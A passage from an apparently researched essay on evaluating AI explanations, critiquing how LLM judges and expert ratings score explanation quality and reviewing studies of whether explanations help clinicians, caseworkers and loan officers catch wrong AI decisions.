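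Suppose a language model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia, as the models that Caruana and colleagues studied did. It recommends sending a pneumonia patient home and gives her asthma as the reason. When researchers delete the asthma from her record, the recommendation changes. The model's explanations mention asthma when, and only when, it affects the recommendation, and a reader can use them to predict all its other recommendations. The model would get a perfect score for faithfulness even though it would send home a patient who needs intensive care.

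## Do ratings and model judges measure the quality of an explanation?

Testing faithfulness takes many runs of the model, so many developers have experts score the explanations instead. The experts rate each explanation, often from 1 to 5, on qualities such as clarity, completeness and usefulness, using a rubric that describes what earns each score. Expert time is expensive, so developers also have an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, apply the rubric to thousands of cases.

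### A judge for hospital predictions

*Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025) describes xHAIM, which predicts, for example, whether intensive care patients have fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or will die within 48 hours. A language model summarises the relevant parts of a patient's record, and a smaller model trained on hospital data makes the prediction. A language model then writes an explanation from the summaries, the prediction and reference medical knowledge, citing the patient's documents.

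The judge, ChatGPT, works in two stages. One prompt tells it to look for faults in the explanation. A second prompt tells it to use that critique as a checklist and give marks from 1 to 5 for citation accuracy, factual correctness and overall quality, which covers coherence, concision and clinical usefulness. To check the judge, two people marked 50 explanations for each of two tasks. Both were authors of the paper. The judge then marked 1,000 explanations by itself. These are the average marks:

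| Task and quality | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Judge, same 50 | Judge, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, citations | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.18 | 4.15 |
| Pleural effusion, factual correctness | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| Pleural effusion, overall quality | 3.84 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| Death within 48 hours, citations | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.42 | 3.54 |
| Death within 48 hours, factual correctness | 3.64 | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.48 |
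| Death within 48 hours, overall quality | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.04 | 3.86 |

Petridis and colleagues describe this as strong alignment with human judgement. The averages are close, but they do not show whether the judge and the annotators agreed about any particular explanation. If the annotators gave one explanation a 5 and another a 3, and the judge did the reverse, both averages would be 4. The paper reports no correlation or kappa that would measure agreement on individual explanations.

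The judge's marks for overall quality are a particular concern because they barely vary. For pleural effusion, its 50 marks average 3.90, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the judge gave only whole marks, the only set that fits is 45 fours and five threes. The same calculation for the mortality explanations gives 46 fours, three fives and one three. The judge therefore gave a 4 to 91 of the 100 explanations. Giving every explanation a 4 would have come within 0.2 points of each annotator's average.

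The overall quality score also stayed level when other measures were worse. The mortality explanations scored lower than the pleural effusion explanations for citations and factual correctness, and the predictions behind them were weaker. The version of xHAIM with the best average performance had an AUC of 98.3 per cent for pleural effusion and 83.3 per cent for mortality. Yet on the 1,000 explanations, overall quality was 3.85 for one task and 3.86 for the other.

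Petridis and colleagues do not report whether explanations of wrong predictions scored lower than explanations of right ones. They could have made this comparison, because they had the true outcomes they used to calculate the AUC.

One of the explanations they print supports a prediction that a patient has a low risk of dying within 48 hours. It cites a chest X-ray that showed slightly less fluid in the lungs and acknowledges severe heart valve disease. If the patient had died the next day, the citations would still be accurate and the prose coherent, so the explanation could earn the same ratings. It also says the model "likely weighed" the improvement more heavily than the heart disease. That is a guess, because the language model that wrote the explanation received the prediction but not the calculation behind it.

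### Ratings from four points of view

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM judges on a larger scale, using GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of conventional models that predicted things like house prices, breast cancer and whether a customer would leave a phone company. The explanations included SHAP and LIME scores, counterfactuals and summaries of how a whole model behaved. GPT-5.4 took the role of a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or a non-technical end user and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, giving 138,016 ratings in total. Among explanations shown as text only, clarity averaged 5.70, while actionability, meaning how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step, averaged 2.89.

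The researchers compared these ratings with those of 48 participants recruited online. The main comparison used four text explanations of predictions about a single phone customer. Across the 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the average human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.693. This doesn't show that people and GPT-5.4 agreed on which explanation was best, because the figure pools different qualities. It could be high just because both rated the explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness.

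The correlations for single qualities ranged from a perfect 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 preferred the explanations that people found less useful. Each correlation is based on only four explanations, and two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly by chance one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the patterns exploratory.

The assigned role changed the ratings considerably. When GPT-5.4 acted as an end user, it rated the same explanations 1.84 points lower for simplicity, 1.21 lower for clarity and 1.05 lower for actionability than when it acted as a developer. These differences show how GPT-5.4 portrays a customer. The human study did not test whether real customers, managers and developers differ in the same way, though the differences are plausible because a list of SHAP scores is harder for a customer to read.

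The faithfulness ratings are harder to defend, because GPT-5.4 saw the prediction and the explanation but ran no experiment on the model. The prompt named the explanation method, which accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the ratings, with SHAP highest and LIME lowest. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been rating SHAP's reputation. The ratings had almost no relationship (−0.127) with a test that removed the most important features and measured the effect on the model's output. Adding a plot to the text also raised the ratings, although plotting SHAP scores does not make them more accurate.

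Another question was how well the explanation helped the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little. Answering it requires knowing roughly how reliable the model is. The example prompt in the paper includes a prediction that a customer will stay, with a probability of 0.904, but not whether the customer stayed or how often the model is right.

Ratings also depend on which model gives them. The researchers repeated the text-only ratings with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Faithfulness ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude correlated at 0.707, but overall interpretability ratings from Claude and Mistral correlated at −0.015, so one model's rating did not help predict the other's.

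### Rewording the question

A judge's marks can also depend on how the developer words the rubric. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had 25 judges assess 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. For example, one asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also repeated an instruction unchanged to control for chance.

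Rewording the instruction reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8 per cent of the time when the instruction stayed the same, but 79.2 per cent of the time when it changed. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one step on the scale. When the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss fell to 7.4 percentage points, so asking for fine distinctions causes much of the instability.

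Accuracy was also poor on the five-point scale. The best judge matched the experts' coherence rating for 45.2 per cent of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8 per cent. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other wordings of their prompt. They also used general tasks rather than explanations of decisions, and none of their judges came from OpenAI, whose models did the scoring for xHAIM and XAI-Arena. However, both of those projects also used scales with at least five points.

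### Missing the change that matters

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both the invariance and the sensitivity of a judge. Invariance is the share of harmless edits, such as a change of format, after which the judge's verdict stays the same. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes. Both measures are needed because a judge that always answers 4 has a perfect invariance of 1, but its sensitivity is 0 and its ratings are uninformative.

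They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. A meaningful edit might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Three people decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader. The judges' average invariance was 0.945, but their average sensitivity was only 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. They detected 44.5 per cent of the edits that extended a claim to a new subject area and 21 per cent of those that removed a hedge such as "may". If the same weakness carries over to explanations, changing "the debts may have contributed" to "the debts caused the refusal" would often leave an explanation's score unchanged.

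Explanations can also leave out reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tests language models on rule-based decisions and looks for gaps in the justifications of correct answers. Grading only the answers would miss these gaps, so a judge has to find them in the justifications.

*LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of LLM judges accepting an incomplete explanation. A model concluded from two facts that a system was "controlled", but left out the rule linking them to that conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the LLM judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves. A judge could similarly accept "the applicant earns $28,000, so we refuse the loan" although the explanation never states the lender's minimum income.

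*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LLM judges' and clinicians' verdicts on whether a chatbot's answers to patients were complete. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To catch 90 per cent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have needed to review over 90 per cent of all answers. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6 per cent of the time, a disagreement that comparing verdicts alone would have missed.

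### A good mark for a wrong decision

Even a judge without these weaknesses could give full marks to the explanation of a wrong decision. Suppose two patients have identical records, and the model predicts that both will survive and gives the same explanation for each prediction. One patient then dies. A judge that sees only the record and the explanation must give both explanations the same mark, because it sees the same information in both cases.

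Some wrong decisions leave evidence in the file. If the model misread a payslip, for example, a rater using a rubric for factual correctness would mark the explanation down. A rater using a rubric for completeness would notice an omission, such as the heart failure in the trastuzumab example, only if they knew to look for it.

Adding "Is the decision correct?" to the rubric helps only if the rater can work out the answer. If the rater is another language model, it may miss the same errors as the first model, and adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading judges from seven model families made such similar errors that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

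An explanation of a wrong decision can deserve a high mark if the rating measures faithfulness. But it is a mistake to treat a high mark for clarity, citations or general quality as a reason to rely on the decision.

### What ratings can still do

Developers can afford to rate every explanation a system writes, and the ratings can catch gross errors, such as a citation to a document that isn't in the record. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using XAI-Arena to screen large numbers of explanations and decide which ones need a human study, rather than to replace people. Model judges are better at answering narrow questions than at giving broad ratings. In *JudgeSense*, the best judge assessed 96 per cent of factual statements correctly. A developer could therefore replace "rate the citations from 1 to 5" with a yes-or-no question about each citation.

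Developers can also correct for a judge's known errors. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge flags 80 per cent of faulty explanations and 10 per cent of sound ones. If it flags 30 per cent of a new batch, the share that is faulty is about (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 29 per cent. The correction works badly for a weak judge because small changes in the measured error rates have a large effect on the estimate. If a judge flags 35 per cent of faulty explanations, 25 per cent of sound ones and 30 per cent of the new batch, the formula gives 50 per cent. Raising the rate for sound explanations from 25 to 26 per cent lowers the estimate to 44 per cent. The correction estimates how many explanations are faulty but doesn't show which ones.

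Checking a model judge against human labels also depends on the quality of those labels. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets used to check judges. A judge could match such labels partly by judging text on its length.

### Testing the ratings on known mistakes

A developer who wants to use ratings as evidence about decisions can first test whether they fall when the decision is wrong:

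1. **Collect cases with known answers, including many wrong decisions.** If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a random sample of 50 contains only about five mistakes. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between right and wrong decisions would be about 0.46 points. With 100 of each, it would be about 0.14.
2. **Compare explanations for the same case.** Wrong decisions are often about harder cases, which could lower the marks by itself. In a system like xHAIM, where the explanation writer receives the prediction as an input, developers can give it the opposite prediction for the same patient and see whether the marks fall. They still need real mistakes as well, since a reversed prediction may be easier to spot.
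3. **Plant incomplete reasons.** *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for a correct answer with a key step missing from its reasoning. Experts should check that the step is really missing before anyone uses the example to test a judge.
4. **Hide the answer key from the raters.** Someone who knows that the patient died will probably mark down the explanation for predicting survival. The difference would then reflect what the rater knew about the outcome. The raters should also be people who did not build the system.
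5. **Ask for a verdict as well as marks.** Raters should say whether they think the decision is right and how sure they are, so that the researchers can count the wrong decisions they accepted.
6. **Repeat the ratings with a reworded rubric.** Any difference between right and wrong decisions should be larger than the change that rewording causes.
7. **Report the marks separately for right and wrong decisions.** The report should also show how often the judge and the human raters agreed on individual explanations.

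If explanations of correct decisions average 4.1 and explanations of wrong ones average 4.0, the developer can still use the ratings to improve the writing, but a 4 gives a doctor almost no reason to accept the prediction. If the averages are 4.1 and 2.8, a low rating is a good reason to send the case for review. This comparison must use the kind of decision the system will make, because a judge that detects wrong diagnoses of pleural effusion may not detect wrong predictions of death.

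## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

A loan officer reviewing a model's refusals needs explanations that help catch errors, such as a misread payslip, more than explanations that score well on a rubric. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept.

### What a fair test needs

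The comparison group must see the model's answer without an explanation. If it sees no answer, any difference could come from the advice itself. Researchers also need to know which answers are wrong, and to report separately how often people accepted right and wrong ones. The oncology trial in which fact-checking more than doubled clinicians' trust did not report these rates separately. Higher trust does not mean that people are catching more errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more with explanations than without them, but explanations could have this effect whether or not the dermatologists spotted the system's mistakes.

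Separate figures for right and wrong decisions matter because explanations can raise reviewers' overall accuracy while leading them to accept more wrong decisions. In an invented example, two groups of loan officers each review 200 of a model's decisions, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Officers who see only the decision accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Officers who also read an explanation accept 95 per cent of the right ones and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. A review counts as correct when the officer accepts a right decision or rejects a wrong one, so the first group gets 148 reviews correct (74 per cent) and the second gets 166 (83 per cent). However, the second group accepts 26 wrong decisions, compared with 20 for the first.

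If the model were right only half the time and the officers behaved in the same way, both groups would get 65 per cent of their reviews correct, and the explanations would bring no benefit. They only made the officers 15 percentage points more likely to accept any decision, which improves accuracy when most decisions are right. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions is a better measure of whether people can tell them apart, and it is 30 points in both groups.

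### Wrong advice misleads people without any explanation

Some well-known results about over-reliance concern bad advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

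Language models can have a similar effect. In a trial of flawed ChatGPT suggestions, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, and those who received the flawed version reasoned significantly worse. We can't tell from the trial whether the fluent reasons given with the errors added to the harm the errors did, because no group received the same errors without reasons.

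The same problem exists outside medicine. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent.

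| Suggestions seen | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| 53–73% right | 57.1% |
| 80–93% right | 73.2% |
| 96–100% right | 76.3% |

Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on the easy questions, where it fell by two-thirds. Caseworkers without a chatbot did best on these questions, so people who followed the wrong suggestions were giving up answers they would probably have got right. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for those without one, but they would have scored 100 per cent by copying every suggestion.

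Gosciak and colleagues call this second problem an underreliance plateau. It complicates the usual case for human review, because reviewers who override a very accurate system can add more errors than they remove. The experiment varied only whether the suggestions were correct, so it does not show whether giving reviewers better reasons would have reduced either mistake.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

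*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of explanation formats among specialists. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States reviewed 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. They typed in a diagnosis for each one. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

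The table shows how the groups did. Where it gives a range, one figure is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was factually correct and the other is for cases where it was incorrect.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
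| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

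The last column gives little support to that conclusion. From the figures, the group with little or no explanation followed 28 per cent of wrong diagnoses, and the step-by-step group followed 30 per cent. The step-by-step group followed a larger share of right diagnoses, but it was also shown more of them. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 15 cases out of 20 to 16. One more correct case in 20 could add up to 5 points to the group's score, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

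Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of the advice's quality. First, they ran a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning still had odds of a right answer about 1.7 times those of the group shown little or no explanation. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant. The percentages they report imply that only eight cases remained. Radiologists with advice got 90 to 96 per cent of these right, so GPT-4 was probably right in all or nearly all of them. The eight cases are therefore a poor test of whether an explanation helps when the diagnosis is wrong.

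The result for lists is clearer and more worrying. Even when the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time. It was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the right diagnosis was second on the list.

In one case, a woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step explanation correctly named melanoma of the eye. The list of five conditions left it out and described metastatic carcinoma as the best fit. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of conditions it leaves out. This is awkward for designers, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

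### The same explanations in different hands

A study of skin disease led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, with colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, compared lay people with primary care doctors. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that participants saw medical images and an AI prediction. Some saw only the system's confidence alongside the prediction, while others also received similar images, a heat map, or a language model's plain-language explanation.

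In one study, lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of help made them more accurate on average, mostly because they recognised more harmless moles, but they improved largely by deferring to the system. They trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. The explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

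Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that a wrong prediction hurt lay people's performance more than a right one helped it. Their performance still improved overall because the AI models were very good. By the same arithmetic as in the loan officers' example, a weaker model could have made it worse.

The doctors mostly resisted wrong advice. They did best with the prediction alone, and the language model's explanations improved their accuracy less than any other form of explanation. Xu suggests that doctors check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the tasks. The doctors had to list possible diagnoses, which is harder than the yes-or-no question about a mole that the lay people answered.

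The study also found that people deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. One response, which Zewe reports, is to require users to commit to a diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. This resembles the earlier idea of having loan officers justify each refusal before they read the model's reasons.

However, asking people to form their own view first can make the system's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a view, but did little when they came after. The two findings would be consistent if doctors who see the suggestion early follow it more often, gaining from good advice and losing from bad advice. In that case, the better order depends on how often the system is wrong.

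### True explanations of wrong answers

An earlier study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), suggests that an explanation can mislead because it is accurate. In it, 85 doctors and medical students judged chest X-rays with an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same image classifier produced all the findings. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations, so they sounded like a radiologist's.

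Written explanations alone caused significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall. Critics of medical explanations might have expected heat maps to do worse. A heat map may help because it shows the doctor where to look. For example, a sentence about fluid at the base of the lung is easier to check when the map highlights the wrong place.

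Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation could be rated highly even when the AI's finding was wrong, because it can describe the image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed and gave a poor explanation. The poor explanation alerted participants to the error, and they did better than when they saw the finding alone. In another, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave a highly rated explanation, and participants tended to agree with the finding. When the AI was right, a poor explanation made people doubt the correct finding.

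If developers make an explanation's facts more accurate without improving the decision, the remaining wrong decisions would therefore be harder to catch, because every claim could be true, as in the trastuzumab example. Better explanations may also help less than developers hope. In a trial of 111 medical students, misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

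In the radiology results, by contrast, radiologists who saw a list followed a wrong first diagnosis less often when its explanation was factually correct (63.3 per cent of the time) than when it was not (80.0 per cent). These figures come from only a handful of cases, so they don't refute the X-ray study, but they suggest that the danger of accurate explanations varies with the format.

### Arguments on both sides

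If an explanation that argues for an answer makes people accept it, one remedy is to argue against the answer as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with about 25 people in each of five groups. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Participants had finished high school, and the researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves.

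| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, because people who read the full trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no trace or explanation, and accepted far more of the right ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large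 as it was for people who read arguments on both sides, and both groups judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly.

Reviewers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, which matters most when a wrong decision could do serious harm. But the rate was 7.3 points lower than when they saw no explanation, a difference of seven answers out of about a hundred. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so the true effect could be much larger or zero.

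The arguments against an answer were also often generic. DeepSeek-R1 answered one problem correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes someone might make in such a calculation, such as forgetting a factor of a half. DeepSeek-R1 had made none of them. A list of possible mistakes may only make readers more cautious. A useful argument against a loan refusal would be specific, for example that the payslip shows $38,000 but the refusal was based on $28,000.

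People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for reasoning traces, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this confusion between plausibility and faithfulness.

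People accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful. But they judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7 per cent correct, compared with 55.8 per cent). An unconvincing explanation can therefore be useful as a warning that the answer may be wrong. A developer who polished every trace until readers found it helpful might remove that warning.

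The experiment is only a partial test of Miller's evaluative AI, because Palod and colleagues still showed participants the model's answer first.

### Reasons compared with sources

Unlike participants in that experiment, those in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) could look things up. The study asked 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from an invented assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

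| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative gaps mean people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more likely. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful to a reviewer because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

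Adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, undoing most of the protection the sources had given. Many chatbots and search engines give both explanations and sources. People may feel that a well-argued answer with links needs no further checking.

Participants opened links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still got almost two-thirds of these questions wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A loan officer whose system links to the wrong clause of the lending policy would be less likely to catch a wrong decision.

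Kim and colleagues also found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Software that flags contradictions might help readers catch more of them.

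### Telling reviewers when to be suspicious

Reviewers can also be told which answers to check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but three of these recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

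Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings gave no reasons, so the trial is evidence that reviewers can benefit from a signal that isn't an explanation. This figure combines cases with and without errors, so some of the gain could come from physicians trusting good recommendations more readily.

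The warnings would also work less well if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT, a problem that weakens panels of LLM judges too. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and three independent models may well detect planted errors more easily than the errors language models tend to make themselves.

### Why the results differ

Expertise explains part of the disagreement. The doctors in the skin study had enough training to spot a bad explanation, but the lay people did not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees more often agreed with wrong AI advice. But the mammography experiment and radiologists' responses to lists of diagnoses are reasons not to rely on seniority.

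How easily a reviewer can check the answer may matter more than the reviewer's job title. The same paper cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. The exam study found a similar pattern within a single group. People who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80.0 per cent of the time with no explanation and 61.5 per cent of the time with arguments on both sides. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, the figures were 47.4 per cent with no explanation and 64.0 per cent with arguments on both sides. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that doubts about an answer would help someone who is unsure and distract someone who already knows it.

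This suggests that reviewers need different help with different parts of the same job. A link to the payslip is enough to check an income, but no single document can show whether a business plan is realistic, and a confident paragraph in the plan's favour is more likely to persuade reviewers than to inform them.

The format of an explanation affects whether it gives people a reason to disagree. Arguments on both sides, which had a promising result, included reasons against the model's answer. The lists of diagnoses in the radiology study, which caused harm, also presented alternatives, but they supported the first diagnosis and explained why the others were less likely. This made them closer to one-sided arguments.

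The experiments also differ in how many wrong answers they included and how they measured success. The advice that Spitzer and colleagues gave to the step-by-step group was 80 per cent right, and they found a large gain in accuracy. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong and focused on whether people accepted them. Explanations that make people more trusting will look good in the first kind of study and bad in the second, even if their effect on readers is the same.

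The evidence does not support relying on explanations to catch wrong decisions. In the two studies of lay people that report the figures, explanations that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 11 to 14 points, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. Among the radiologists, step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often they accepted wrong diagnoses. Sources that people can open and warnings about particular cases have had better results so far, but the evidence for each comes mainly from a single experiment.

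### What researchers have not tested

Participants in these experiments judged between six and 80 items and knew they were in a study. None of them reviewed real cases for months, with a queue of work and responsibility for the result. A loan officer who has seen 500 good decisions in a row may stop reading the explanations, and short experiments can't detect that.

Longer studies in working offices and clinics have not tested whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) covers 17,676 completed visits to 179 physicians in June and July 2025, with follow-up to the end of that year. It compared patients whose visits included access to a medical chatbot with patients whose visits did not,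 so no group received the chatbot's advice without its reasons.

Doctors in practice may also rely on AI less than doctors in experiments do. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This is some evidence that the physicians weren't copying the assessment, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

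These studies also used older models. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and Kim and colleagues collected their answers in the summer of 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but they write better, so their remaining mistakes may come with more persuasive reasons. Reviewers would also see fewer mistakes, which could make them less alert.

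None of these trials compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones either. Researchers have put great effort into measuring whether explanations report what drove a decision, assuming that faithful explanations help the people who oversee the model. An experiment could test this assumption directly by showing reviewers the same wrong decisions with either a faithful or an unfaithful explanation. If the model relied on an applicant's postcode, for example, some reviewers would be told so and others would be told that the decision was based on the applicant's debts.

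Real-world trials need many reviews when the model is rarely wrong. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share of wrong decisions that reviewers accept, researchers would need about 390 wrong decisions in each group. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, each group needs almost 20,000 reviews, and someone has to work out afterwards which decisions were wrong.

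A lender could get an answer sooner by adding invented applications with known errors to its officers' normal queue and randomly showing or hiding the model's explanation. The officers would know that some files were tests, but not which ones. No real applicant would be refused a loan for the sake of the experiment.

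## Can the person affected use an explanation to correct or change a decision?

Reviewers will miss some wrong decisions, and the person affected may then be the only one left to object. A refused loan applicant can contest the refusal, which means showing that it is wrong and having the lender reverse it, or seek recourse, which means changing their circumstances and applying again.

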